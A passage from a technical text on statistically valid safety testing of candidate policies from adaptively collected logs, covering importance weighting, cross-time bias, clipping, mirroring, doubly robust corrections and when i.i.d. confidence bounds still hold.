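A short list can also be combined with a separate training set. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) train five candidates that differ in how readily they fall back on the existing policy. They test the candidates one after another on the same held-out data, each with error probability δ/5, and return the first that passes. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the rate of wrong approvals stayed within the allowed 5%. With at least 1,000 observations, the method found improvements more often than the single-candidate test from 2015. Thomas had listed this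 kind of test as future work. The result covers one round with independent data, so an approval loop would need to combine the method with a martingale bound.

When developers react to each result over <em>T</em> rounds, the list has to include every candidate they might have proposed. Dividing δ equally over the 2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1 tests in the tree is safe but wasteful. Feng and colleagues instead pass the error probability assigned to a test on to later tests whenever a change is approved. In their simulation of 15 tests on 800 cases, where most changes were real improvements, equal division approved two changes on average and their method approved 4.5. Two versions that also accounted for the similarity between successive models approved 5 and 5.5.

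Many searches cover infinitely many policies, for example every setting of a model's parameters. ln(*K*/δ) is then infinite, but policies that choose the same action in nearly every situation have nearly the same estimate, so a finite number of policies can represent the whole class. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses this to prove a bound that holds for a whole class even when the behavior policy changes with the results, provided that no action's probability falls below a minimum set in advance. The bound limits the expected shortfall of the chosen policy compared with the best one in the class. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as it would with independent data.

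The constants make this bound unusable as a safety test. In the running example with just two policies, "always A" and "always B", it guarantees only that the expected shortfall after 2,000 episodes is at most about 430, even though no cost can exceed 1. Reducing this limit to 0.05 would take about 200 billion episodes. Sharper proofs could reduce the constants, but Zhan and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, every method's shortfall grows with the square root of the complexity of the class. A team that wants to search a large class is therefore better off using old data to pick one candidate, or a short list, and testing it on new data.

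## Combining data from several policies and limiting large weights

The test data may come from several behavior policies, even when the developer fixes the candidate before any of the data arrive. In the running example, the second policy collects half of the log if it passes the interim test. The tester must then decide which probability to divide by.

### Three ways to weight a mixed log

The method used so far, *own-policy* weighting, gives an episode with B a weight of 3 under the first policy and 1.2 under the second.

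The *balance heuristic* divides by the average probability over all policies in the log, counting each policy in proportion to its number of episodes. If both policies ran for 1,000 episodes, the average probability of B is 35%, and every episode with B has a weight of 0.6/0.35 = 1.71, whichever policy was running. The method comes from multiple importance sampling, which Veach and Guibas introduced in 1995 for computer graphics.

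*Self-normalized importance sampling* keeps the own-policy weights but divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. (Self-normalized inequalities, a family of confidence bounds, are a different thing.)

The balance heuristic avoids extreme weights. If the first policy took B only 1% of the time, its own-policy weight for B would be 60, but the averaged weight would be 2.4. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, note that when the number of episodes from each policy is fixed in advance, averaging never gives a larger variance than own-policy weighting. Averaging also needs only the average policy to cover the candidate's actions, so a policy that never takes B can still contribute data. In the running example, if the second policy were certain to take over after episode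 1,000, averaging would cut the standard error from 0.0052 to 0.0047, about the same reduction as collecting 21% more data.

### Two episodes in which averaging fails

The advantage depends on a schedule fixed in advance. Suppose there are two episodes, action B causes harm with probability 0.5, and action A never does. The first policy, which takes B 20% of the time, runs in episode 1. If that episode is harmful, the second policy, which takes B 50% of the time, runs in episode 2; otherwise the first policy runs again. An interim test that measures reward might switch policies this way if the harmful event also earned reward, as a misleading headline earns clicks. The candidate takes B 60% of the time, so its true expected harm is 0.3.

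With the averaged denominator, there are two cases:

- Episode 1 is harmful with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The second policy then runs, the average probability of B is 0.35, and each harm counts 1.71. Episode 2 adds 0.25 harms on average, so the estimate is 1.71 × 1.25 / 2 = 1.07.
- Episode 1 is harmless with probability 0.9. The first policy runs again and each harm counts 3. Episode 2 adds 0.1 harms on average, so the estimate is 3 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.15.

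The expected estimate is 0.1 × 1.07 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.242, about a fifth too low. If the rule is reversed, so that the second policy runs only after a harmless first episode, the expected estimate is 0.358. Own-policy weights give the right answer under both rules:

| Method | Second policy runs after a harmful episode | Second policy runs after a harmless episode |
|---|---|---|
| Own-policy weights | 0.300 | 0.300 |
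| Averaged denominator | 0.242 | 0.358 |
| Self-normalized | 0.156 | 0.232 |

The averaged denominator fails because the weight for episode 1 depends on which policy runs in episode 2, which is unknown until episode 1 ends. If the second policy always ran in episode 2, the expected weighted harm would be 0.171 in episode 1 and 0.429 in episode 2, so the high second figure would offset the low first one and the average would be exactly 0.3. Under the original rule, a harm in episode 1 still always gets the low weight, but the second policy runs in only a tenth of cases, so episode 2 offsets little of the shortfall. After subtracting 0.3 from each, the terms are not martingale differences, and even their sum does not have expected value zero.

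Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2025) call this *cross-time bias* in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, and show that it can occur even when the policy being evaluated is independent of all the data. The bias is easy to overlook because the standard description of the method is correct for fixed policies. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still introduces the balance heuristic as unbiased.

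Self-normalization has a different problem, which is that it biases the estimate even with a single fixed policy. With one episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is the observed cost, so its expected value is the behavior policy's harm rate, not the candidate's. The bias shrinks quickly with more episodes and is only about 0.00001 for 1,000 episodes of the running example under the first policy. Thomas and colleagues use self-normalized estimates to rank possible candidates because these estimates are less noisy, but don't use them in the safety test.

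A tester can still use the idea with a martingale bound. If $c$ is the candidate's true harm rate, $W_t(C_t - c)$ has expected value zero given the history, because the weights average 1. The tester can therefore check each value of $c$ and keep those consistent with the data. When harm is rare, this reduces the variance only slightly, by about 2% under the first policy.

### The size of the bias in a longer log

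An example with only two episodes exaggerates the effect of averaging. The earlier illustration, in which B causes either 4 or 12 harms in the first half with equal probability, is more realistic. If the interim test approves the second policy after 4 harms, the averaged denominator gives an estimate of 0.0286 in that case and 0.038 after 12 harms. The mean is 0.0333 instead of the correct 0.032. The error is on the cautious side because the second policy ran after good early results. If the interim test approved the second policy after 12 harms instead, the mean would be 0.0307, and the candidate would look safer than it is.

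A bias of 0.0013 is about a quarter of the standard error, and collecting more data does not necessarily reduce that fraction. As long as chance decides the interim test, the bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error and takes up the same share of the margin. If the second policy is clearly good or clearly bad, more data make the test's result nearly certain. The schedule is then effectively fixed, and the bias shrinks faster than the standard error.

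Averaging is harmless in the common situation where the operator runs both policies side by side and tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between them. Given the history, the probability of B is then 35% in every episode, so 0.35 is the behavior policy's probability and dividing by it is own-policy weighting. The operator can change the coin's odds in response to earlier results, as long as each episode's weight uses the odds that applied to that episode.

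### Repairs that work only in the limit

The same difficulty arose in adaptive importance sampling, where a statistician draws samples from one distribution to learn about another and improves the sampling distribution as the sampling proceeds. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (Cornuet and co-authors, 2009) proposed recomputing the weights of all past samples after each round, using the average of the distributions tried so far. *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (Marin, Pudlo and Sedki, 2012) points out that this makes the samples depend on one another over long stretches and introduces a bias that no theory had controlled.

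Their remedy is to choose each new distribution using only the latest sample, with own-policy weights, and to average the denominators once, at the end. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of rounds grows, if the round sizes $N_t$ increase fast enough that the sum of $1/N_t$ is finite. The proof does not give an error probability after any particular number of rounds. The two-episode case follows both of their rules, and its expected estimate is still 0.242.

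Biswas and Zhu consider a buyer who can buy data from several existing policies at different prices and decides after each observation which policy to sample next. The final share of the data from each policy and the averaged denominator therefore both depend on the outcomes. They prove that the estimate is still approximately normal around the true value in large samples, because their purchasing rule makes the shares converge to fixed values. Their proof replaces the random final average with its limit and shows that the difference is negligible compared with the standard error.

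An approval loop can fail that condition. In the running example, the second policy's share of the log is either zero or a half, depending on the interim verdict. Unless that verdict is nearly certain, the share does not settle on one value, and the result does not apply. Even where the result applies, its intervals are approximate, while a safety test with an error probability of 5% needs a bound that holds at its actual sample size.

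### Repairs from policy optimization

*Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Papini, Metelli and colleagues, 2019) presents OPTIMIST, an algorithm that reuses old data to train policies. It uses the balance heuristic to estimate every possible policy's reward from all past episodes, then runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate. To limit the influence of rare, very large weights, it truncates them at a threshold that rises with the amount of data. *Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback* (2020) also combines the balance heuristic with truncation.

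Truncation limits large weights but does not remove cross-time bias. The confidence bound of Papini and colleagues assumes independent samples from fixed policies, whereas OPTIMIST chooses each policy based on earlier outcomes, so the theorem as stated does not cover the algorithm's data. The bound is also wide. If the first policy had collected all 2,000 episodes of the running example, which would satisfy the assumption, the upper bound would be 0.15 above the estimate, or three times the cost limit.

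Montenegro and colleagues say that cross-time bias seems hard to quantify or control, so they avoid it. They weight each episode by its own policy and give each batch a constant share of the estimate, decided in advance. To prevent very large weights, they replace a weight $w$ with

$$\frac{1}{(1-\lambda)/w + \lambda},$$

which can never exceed $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight of 3 becomes 2.5 and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.53. This adds a bias of its own, but one they can calculate a limit for, and they make $\lambda$ smaller as data accumulate. They then apply Freedman's inequality, a martingale bound that takes the variance into account. For the running example under the first policy, the expected estimate with $\lambda = 0.1$ would be 0.028 instead of 0.032. A test of cost would have to add an allowance for the difference.

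In their experiment on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, a version with the balance heuristic learned about as well as theirs. Cross-time bias may therefore do little harm in training, where the next round can correct a slightly wrong step, but a safety test has no later round to correct its errors. The balance heuristic also requires the operator to store every old policy and compute the probability of every logged episode under each of them.

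A tester can recover much of the benefit of averaging while keeping own-policy weights. If $\mu$ is the candidate's expected cost and $\lambda_t$ is a predictable multiplier, then $\lambda_t(W_tC_t - \mu)$ is still a martingale difference, so a bound on the sum of these terms is valid and gives a bound on $\mu$. In the running example, the tester could set the multiplier to 1 in the first half and, if the second policy takes over, to 2.2 in the second half, because outcomes under that policy are 2.2 times less noisy. If the second policy is certain to run, this achieves about four-fifths of the reduction in standard error that averaging would. The tester has to estimate the 2.2 from earlier data, but a poor estimate only makes the bound wider.

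### Weights in long episodes

Weights can grow with the length of an episode whichever denominator is used. For a single decision under the first policy, the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. For an episode of ten such decisions, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each further decision roughly doubles the data needed for the same precision. Under the second policy, which is much closer to the candidate, the average squared weight is 1.04 for one decision and 1.48 for ten.

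The most effective way to keep weights small is to propose candidate policies that stay close to the current policy. Tangri and Calliess do this by penalizing a candidate during training for departing from the current policy. Several small updates may then need less data than one large update, although each needs its own test.

When the log records a cost after each decision, *per-decision weights* also help. The cost of decision $k$ depends on the actions up to that point but not on later ones, so its weight needs only the ratios up to $k$:

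$$\text{weighted cost of the episode} = \sum_k \left(\prod_{j \le k} \frac{\pi(a_j \mid s_j)}{\beta_t(a_j \mid s_j)}\right) c_k.$$

The later ratios average 1 whatever has happened before, so leaving them out removes noise without changing the expected value. The average squared weight for the first cost in the ten-decision episode falls from 1,024 to 2, but the weight for the last cost is still the full product. Tangri and Calliess use this form for robot control, where costs arise throughout an episode. It does not help when a conversation receives a single harm rating at the end.

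### Clipping is safe for rewards and unsafe for costs

*Clipping* is a more drastic remedy that replaces every weight above a cap with the cap itself. If outcomes cannot be negative, clipping can only lower the expected value of the weighted outcome.

This error does not invalidate the lower bound that Thomas and colleagues compute, because a valid lower bound on the clipped average is also a valid lower bound on the true expected reward. They can choose the cap to get the tightest bound as long as they use separate data, so they set aside a twentieth of the episodes for this. At worst, a badly chosen cap makes a good policy fail the test.

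When the test uses an upper bound on the harm rate, the same error makes approval more likely. Suppose B caused harm with probability 0.10, which would put the candidate's harm rate at 0.068, above the limit. If the first policy collects the data and the tester clips weights at 1.5, B's weight is halved and the expected estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.038, below the limit. As more data are collected, the bound approaches 0.038 instead of 0.068, so the test becomes almost certain to approve this unsafe candidate.

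Tangri and Calliess bound costs from above and do clip weights, so they face this problem directly. Their guarantee assumes that the true weights never exceed the cap, in which case clipping changes nothing. They check this assumption by computing the average clipped weight, which should be 1 and falls below 1 if the cap has removed anything. They prove that, in an episode with one decision, the resulting error is at most the shortfall multiplied by the largest possible cost. In the example above, the average clipped weight is 0.7, so the tester could make the bound valid again by adding 0.3 to it. The corrected bound would be useless with a limit of 0.05, so the check is better for detecting that a cap is too low than for repairing the result.

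In long episodes, the result also depends on whether the tester clips each decision's ratio or the product of the ratios. Suppose two decisions have ratios of 3 and 0.5, and the cap is 2. The product is 1.5, so clipping it changes nothing. Clipping each ratio separately gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is a third too low. Tangri and Calliess clip the product for this reason. They show that with separate clipping, the error has a lower bound that grows with the candidate's excess cost over the current policy, so the test is least reliable for the most dangerous candidates.

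### Mirroring and its price

If costs lie between 0 and 1, the tester can get an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost by weighting $1 - C_t$, the absence of cost, and computing a lower bound $L$ on its expected value. The expected cost is then at most $1 - L$. Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this the mirroring trick and trace it to earlier work by Thomas and co-authors. With this method, clipping the weights is safe, because it can only lower $L$ and so raise the upper bound on cost.

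Mirroring also removes the need to know the largest possible weight. An upper bound computed directly from the weighted costs requires that number, because a harmful episode that hasn't yet appeared in the log could have an enormous weight and account for most of the candidate's expected cost. A lower bound on a nonnegative quantity doesn't require it, because an unseen large value could only raise the true average.

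This adds a lot of variance when harm is rare, because nearly every episode has $1 - C_t = 1$. The weighted outcome is then nearly always the weight itself, so all the variation in the weights becomes noise. Under the first policy, the variance rises from 0.075 to 0.987, about 13 times as much. Under the second, whose weights vary less, it only doubles. For the full log with both policies, the standard error rises from 0.0052 to 0.016.

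This is enough to change the test's result. Suppose the estimate equals the true rate of 0.032. The normal approximation, which is more optimistic than a guaranteed bound, then gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.041 with direct weighting and 0.059 with mirroring, so only direct weighting would meet the limit of 0.05. Mirroring would need almost ten times as much data for the same precision.

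### Doubly robust corrections

Most of the noise that mirroring adds is predictable, so the tester can subtract it. Let $r_t(s,a)$ be a prediction of the cost of action $a$ in situation $s$. A *doubly robust* outcome starts with the predicted cost of the candidate and uses the weight only to correct the prediction error:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid S_t)\, r_t(S_t, a) + W_t\big(C_t - r_t(S_t, A_t)\big).$$

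Given the history, $W_t\, r_t(S_t, A_t)$ and the sum in front have the same expected value, so the predictions cancel and the candidate's expected cost remains. The bound is therefore valid however bad the predictions are, but good predictions make it narrower and bad ones make it wider.

The predictor must be predictable, so the tester may build it only from episodes before $t$. A flexible model trained on the test episodes could memorize the cost of each one. Every correction would then be zero, and the estimate would consist entirely of the model's predictions for actions that were not taken. The tester can refit the model as data arrive, as long as the version used for each episode was trained only on earlier episodes.

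When the tester weights costs directly, predictions barely reduce the variance in the running example. Even knowing the harm rates of A and B exactly would lower the variance under the first policy only from 0.075 to 0.073, because the remaining noise comes from whether a harm occurs. Predictions help more when costs differ widely between situations and can be predicted from the situation.

With mirroring, even a crude prediction makes a large difference. If the tester always predicts "no harm", the mirrored outcome becomes $W_t(1 - C_t - 1) + 1 = 1 - W_tC_t$. This is as noisy as the directly weighted cost, so mirroring no longer adds noise. However, $1 - W_tC_t$ can fall far below zero when a harmful episode has a large weight, so mirroring also loses its advantage and the tester again needs to know the largest weight.

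Waudby-Smith and colleagues offer a compromise. They limit the prediction so that its product with the weight never exceeds a chosen number $k$, which guarantees that the outcome never falls below $-k$. For the first policy of the running example, with "no harm" as the prediction, the variance depends on $k$ as follows:

| $k$ | Variance of the mirrored outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain mirroring) | 0.987 |
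| 1 | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 3 (no limit on the prediction) | 0.075 |

A larger $k$ removes more noise, but the possible values extend further below zero, which makes the confidence bound looser at first. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and colleagues where rewards were easy to predict, larger values of $k$ gave wider bounds early on and narrower ones later. The tester may base $k$ on the weights seen so far, for example their median, since $k$ only has to be predictable.

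The running example needs no clipping or mirroring because the tester knows before the episodes begin that no weight can exceed 3, whichever policy wins the interim test.

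## Deciding whether a method for independent data can still be used

The tester now has 2,000 weighted outcomes, none above 3, and needs an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost. Most statistical software offers bounds whose proofs assume i.i.d. data. Some of these remain valid in an approval loop, depending on which step of the proof used independence. Six methods are common:

- *Hoeffding's bound* uses only the number of observations and their known range.
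- The *Maurer–Pontil empirical Bernstein bound* also uses the sample variance, which makes it narrower when outcomes vary little.
- *Student's t-test* assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed around its expected value.
- The *bootstrap* draws many new samples from the log itself and measures how much their averages differ.
- A *distribution band* limits the whole distribution of the weighted outcomes, and a bound on their mean follows from it.
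- *Plain averages per action* use no weights. The tester divides the harms after each action by the number of times the policy took it, then combines the results using the candidate's probabilities.

| Method | One policy, fixed sample size | Several policies, chosen by earlier results | Stopping when the test passes | Candidate chosen from the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Valid: independent terms, known range | Valid: the proof needs only mean zero given the history and a known range | Fails: the proof covers one sample size, not the luckiest of many | Fails: the terms no longer have mean zero |
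| Maurer–Pontil | Valid: the sample variance tracks the true variance | No guarantee: the variance step needs independence | Fails, as for Hoeffding | Fails, as for Hoeffding |
| t-test | Approximate: the average must be nearly normal | Approximate if the conditional variance sum settles, otherwise unreliable | Fails: the normal curve describes one sample size | Fails, as for Hoeffding |
| Bootstrap | Approximate: resampling imitates independent draws | Unreliable in the same cases as the t-test | Fails, as for the t-test | Fails, as for Hoeffding |
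| Distribution band | Valid: all terms share one distribution | No guarantee: each policy gives a different distribution | Fails, as for Hoeffding | Fails, as for Hoeffding |
| Plain average per action | Valid: outcomes do not affect the number of uses | Biased: outcomes affect the number of uses | Biased for the same reason | Fails unless the bound covers all actions at once |

As shown earlier, martingale bounds also fail in the case in the last column. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) reports this failure in simulations and avoids it by fixing the list of candidates in advance.

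### Testing one batch at a time

The first column also covers data from a single batch, because episodes within a batch are i.i.d. given the earlier batches. In the running example, a 95% bound computed from the second half alone fails at most 5% of the time after either verdict, and therefore at most 5% overall. The candidate must be final before the second half is collected, and harm rates must stay constant within that batch.

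For weighted outcomes between 0 and $R$, with sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$, the Maurer–Pontil bound adds this margin to the average:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Suppose the second policy passed and the estimates equal their true values. The second half alone then gives a margin of 0.026 and an upper bound of 0.058. If the first policy had run for all 2,000 episodes, the upper bound would be 0.062. Both bounds are above the limit of 0.05, but the second half gives the smaller one with half the data because the second policy's weights never exceed 1.2.

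The tester can also keep both halves. With one interim verdict, only two schedules are possible: the first policy throughout, or a switch after episode 1,000. If each schedule were fixed in advance, the episodes would be independent but not necessarily identically distributed, and Hoeffding's bound and the Maurer–Pontil bound both hold for such data. As with a reused test set, one verdict at most doubles the error probability, so testing at δ/2 restores the guarantee. Each further verdict can double the number of schedules, and if the policy changes after every episode, there are far too many for this correction to work.

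### Why the sample variance can mislead

Hoeffding's bound needs no such correction, because its proof handles one term at a time and uses only that term's range and its zero mean given the history. The Maurer–Pontil proof must also show that the sample variance is unlikely to be far below the true variance, but there is no single true variance if earlier outcomes determine how noisy later ones are.

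Yuan (2025), in *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only*, proves a bound of the same general form for martingale differences whose conditional variance sum is a fixed number, then gives a counterexample showing that the bound can fail without that condition. In the counterexample, a random walk takes steps of equal size up or down until its total first exceeds the bound, and then stays where it is. Every step still has mean zero given the history, but the probability that the final total lies beyond the bound approaches 1 as the permitted number of steps grows. The Maurer–Pontil bound, which differs from Yuan's only in its constants, also fails for this walk.

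An approval loop behaves like this walk to the extent that it becomes less noisy after misleadingly good results. In the running example, the effect is limited because the conditional variance sum is about 109 if the second policy passes and 150 if it fails. Yuan also proves a version for when this sum is known to lie within a band, which adds the band's width, here 41, to the observed sum of squares. The tester would need to be sure of the band beforehand, but it depends on the unknown harm rates.

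### The bias of a plain average

The bias in the earlier illustration with 4 or 12 early harms also arises in a much smaller experiment. Suppose action B causes harm with probability 0.5. The operator tries B once, and tries it a second time only if the first try caused no harm.

- With probability 0.5, the first use causes harm. The operator stops, and the average is 1.
- With probability 0.5, it causes none. The second use then gives an average of 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, or 0.25 in expectation.

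The expected average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, although the true rate is 0.5. Repeating B only after a harm would reverse the bias and give 0.375.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that every option's observed average reward is, in expectation, at or below its true mean if a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen and the details of an option's record do not affect the choice among the others. For costs, the observed average is, in expectation, at or above the true mean.

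In simulations with two options, normal noise with standard deviation 1 and eight observations, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.29. With five options and 40 observations, the bias reached −0.37 for an algorithm that always picked the option with the best average. That algorithm still had a bias of about −0.2 after 1,000 observations, because it never returned to options that started badly. For an algorithm that chose at random 10% of the time, the bias essentially disappeared in long runs.

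Nie and colleagues compared three corrections:

- Holding out half the data removed the bias but gave a mean squared error of 101% to 135% of the plain average's.
- Weighting by the probability of selection also removed the bias, but the squared error was 2.4 to 4 times as large.
- Modeling the selection process explicitly left 2% to 18% of the bias and usually reduced the squared error, in some cases to 40%. This correction requires adding random noise to the selection rule during data collection, so it cannot repair an existing log.

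### Why normal approximations can fail

Weighting removes the bias but does not make the average normally distributed. Under the ordinary central limit theorem, an average of many independent terms is nearly normal. For martingale differences, the theorem also requires the conditional variance sum, divided by its expected value, to approach 1. *Confidence Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation from Dependent Samples via Bandit Algorithm* (Kato, 2020) points out that earlier methods met this condition by assuming that the behavior policy converges. That assumption fails if, for example, the operator changes the learning algorithm midway.

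*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two equally good actions. In the first half of the experiment, each action is chosen with probability 50%. In the second half, the action with the better average so far is chosen with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%. Across a million simulated repetitions with a million observations each, the plain average was biased downward, while the weighted average was unbiased but its distribution was clearly not normal.

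The reason is that a weighted outcome's variance depends on the probability of its action. The variance is 2 when that probability is 50%, 1.1 at 90% and 10 at 10%. An action that leads at the halfway point has an average variance of about 1.6 over the experiment, and one that trails has an average of 6. The distribution of the estimate is therefore a mixture of a narrow curve and one about twice as wide. More data do not help, because the actions are equally good and chance decides which one leads, however long the experiment is.

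Using the standard error of whichever branch occurred does not solve the problem, because early errors help determine the branch. Suppose that in the running example the second policy passes whenever the candidate's first-half estimate is below its expected value. An estimate that is too low by chance then makes the second half less noisy, which shrinks the margin and leaves less noise to cancel the early error. If we treat each half's average as normally distributed, a nominal 95% upper bound fails about 5.1% of the time, so the effect is negligible here. But if the loop could set the second half's noise to any level after seeing the first half, the worst rule would raise the failure rate to 11.5%.

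Rare harms are a bigger problem in the running example. If the first policy ran for all 2,000 episodes, the data would be i.i.d., but the t-test's upper bound would still fall below the true 0.032 in about 8% of runs. The whole log is likely to contain only about 16 harms from B, and when it contains fewer, the estimate and its standard error are both too small. A team that relies on a t-test therefore needs to check its accuracy even in cases labeled "approximate" in the table.

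*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) proves that the difference between two actions' plain averages approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows if the actions differ in value, but not if they are equal. Two actions are rarely exactly equal, but if they are close, an enormous sample may be needed before the normal approximation is accurate. Analysts don't know the difference in advance, so they can't tell whether their sample is large enough. The bootstrap has the same weakness because it relies on the same kind of convergence.

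### Corrections that restore normality

The usual correction gives every term or batch the same variance, so that the total variance no longer depends on which policies ran. Zhang and colleagues compute the difference between the actions separately in each batch, divide it by its standard error for that batch and combine the results. In their simulations, which used 25 batches of 100 observations and two actions with the same mean reward, the ordinary statistic was visibly non-normal and its nominal 95% intervals covered the true value less than 95% of the time. Their batchwise statistic is normal in large samples whether or not the actions have the same mean reward, even if the general level of rewards drifts between batches.

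Hadad and colleagues instead weight the individual terms, reducing the influence of those collected when the action had a low probability. This does not help with an action that the algorithm abandons after a few tries. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, by Bibaut, Dimakopoulou and colleagues, extends the idea to policies that respond to the situation, dividing each term by a predictable estimate of its standard deviation. In experiments on 57 public datasets, this method was the only one tested whose intervals covered the true value at about the stated rate.

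All these results concern large samples. They do not guarantee a 5% error probability at 2,000 episodes or correct for the skewness caused by rare harms.

These studies are several years old, and newer comparisons have mixed results. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) found that ordinary normal intervals kept at least 94% coverage, against a nominal 95%, under every allocation rule tested. Most of those rules are designed to estimate all treatments precisely rather than to favor the apparent winner, so large swings in allocation probability are less likely. *Post-ADC Inference* (2026) tested two search algorithms that choose each new measurement based on earlier ones. On a flat function, ordinary tests found nonexistent effects too often. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the error probability among many tests, made the intervals much wider, while a method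 that accounted for the selection process kept the error rate near its nominal level.

In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025), the analyst fits a model of the environment and reruns the data collection in it to see how the estimate varies. The resulting intervals were up to 50% narrower than those of the next best method, with similar coverage. The largest gains were for the worst action, which the algorithms had sampled least. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* notes that the theory behind this approach covers only two data-collection algorithms, so a team using a different one would have to rely on the experimental results.

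### Looking at the data repeatedly

A tester may also be tempted to test the candidate as data arrive and stop at the first pass. Suppose a candidate's expected cost is barely above the limit, and the tester applies a 5% test based on the normal approximation after each of several equal batches. The probability of approving the candidate at some point is then:

| Number of looks | Probability of a wrong approval |
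|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 17% |

With unlimited looks, the probability approaches 100%. Yuan's random walk works for the same reason. A fair random walk eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of its standard deviation, and a tester who stops at that moment records only the excess. Hoeffding's bound is often loose, so a few extra looks may do no harm, but with enough looks it also fails. Bourigault and Bourigault warn that their fixed-sample bound does not permit early stopping.

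If the tester plans ten looks in advance, testing at δ/10 each time restores the guarantee and adds as much width as testing a list of ten candidates. The interim test in the running example does not count as an extra look, because it tests the second policy, not the candidate.

### Rescuing plain averages with a tape

Plain averages are attractive for long episodes, where importance weights can become enormous. If the environment has a limited number of situations and actions, the tester can estimate how often each action in each situation leads to each next situation, then calculate the candidate's expected cost in this estimated environment. This method needs no importance weights or logged probabilities, but the frequencies it uses are biased when earlier results influence the policy.

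*Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) recovers the ordinary bounds for independent data with a thought experiment. Each combination of decision step, situation and action has its own tape, filled with independent outcomes before the experiment starts. Whenever the policy takes that action in that situation at that step, it receives the next outcome on the tape. The resulting data have exactly the same distribution as data from the real loop, but the policy can influence only how many outcomes are read from each tape.

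In the small experiment with B, the tape holds two outcomes. The first outcome and the average of both each have an expected value of 0.5. The bias arises because the operator stops after one outcome only when it is harmful. For any fixed *j*, the average of the first *j* outcomes on a tape is an ordinary i.i.d. average, so Hoeffding's bound applies to it. If the tester computes a bound for every possible *j* and divides the error probability among them, the bounds all hold at once, including the one for the number of uses that actually occurred.

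This union over visit counts puts the number of episodes inside the logarithm. In the running example, with 700 uses of B and 1,300 of A, dividing δ between only the two actions would give a margin of 0.046 for the candidate. Also dividing it among 2,000 possible counts for each action raises the margin to 0.080 and the upper bound to 0.112, more than twice the limit.

In return, the bound remains valid if the tester stops early, because stopping only affects how far the log extends along the tapes. It also limits the harm rates of A and B simultaneously, so it applies to every mixture of the two, including one the developer chose after seeing the data. Madhow and colleagues prove a similar result that covers all deterministic policies at once in episodes with several decisions.

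The argument is stricter than weighting in two respects. Each tape must have the same distribution throughout, so harm rates cannot drift with the seasons. The log must also contain enough uses of every relevant action, and a high average number is not sufficient. Madhow and colleagues construct a loop that explores well half the time and badly otherwise. For any estimator, some environment of this kind makes the error exceed 0.5 with probability greater than a quarter.

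They also suggest avoiding the union by keeping only as many outcomes from each tape as the shortest record contains, and treating those outcomes as independent. This needs more care than they give it, because the number kept can depend on the outcomes themselves. Suppose the operator in the two-use experiment switches to A after a harmful first use of B. The shortest record then contains one outcome if that first use caused harm and none otherwise, so any outcome kept for B is harmful. Fixing the number to keep before collecting data avoids the problem, provided every record turns out to be long enough.

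### Simulating the whole loop

When the proof is unclear, a team can run its entire approval procedure on artificial data with known harm rates and count the mistakes. For the running example:

1. Set A's harm probability to 0.02 and B's just above 0.07, which puts the candidate just above the limit of 0.05.
2. Generate the first 1,000 episodes, run the real interim test, and let its verdict decide which policy generates the rest.
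3. Apply the final test with the production code, including any early stopping and any retraining of the candidate.
4. Repeat the procedure many times and count how often it approves the candidate.

If the true error rate is 5%, the observed rate will usually be between 4.6% and 5.4% in 10,000 runs, and between 4.9% and 5.1% in 100,000 runs. *Confidence intervals for two-stage adaptive designs with subpopulation selection* (2026) used 100,000 simulated trials for each scenario and also reported coverage separately for each interim decision. The separate figures matter because a test can have the right error rate overall but fail too often after one decision and too rarely after another.

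The team should vary the assumed harm rates, since a method can work for one set and fail for another. Problems are most likely to show up when the two possible interim verdicts are about equally likely and when harms are rare. To isolate the effect of the changing policies, the team can replay each simulated run's series of policies on fresh outcomes that had no influence on those policies, as Madhow and colleagues did in 10,000 runs. In their experiment, the typical size of the error was about the same in the original runs and the replays, with weak evidence of a negative bias in the original runs.

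Each simulation should also record how often the procedure approves safe candidates. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies from medicine and related fields. Among the studies for which each measure was relevant, 23 of 32 reported false-positive rates, but only 5 of 12 reported interval coverage and 8 of 35 reported bias. In one simulated trial with 116 participants, an adaptive rule gave the better treatment to 88% of them instead of 50%, but the probability of detecting that this treatment was better fell from 90% to 24%. An approval loop can have the same problem if its current policy rarely takes the actions that the next candidate relies on.

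## Bounds from a known range or variance: Azuma–Hoeffding and Freedman

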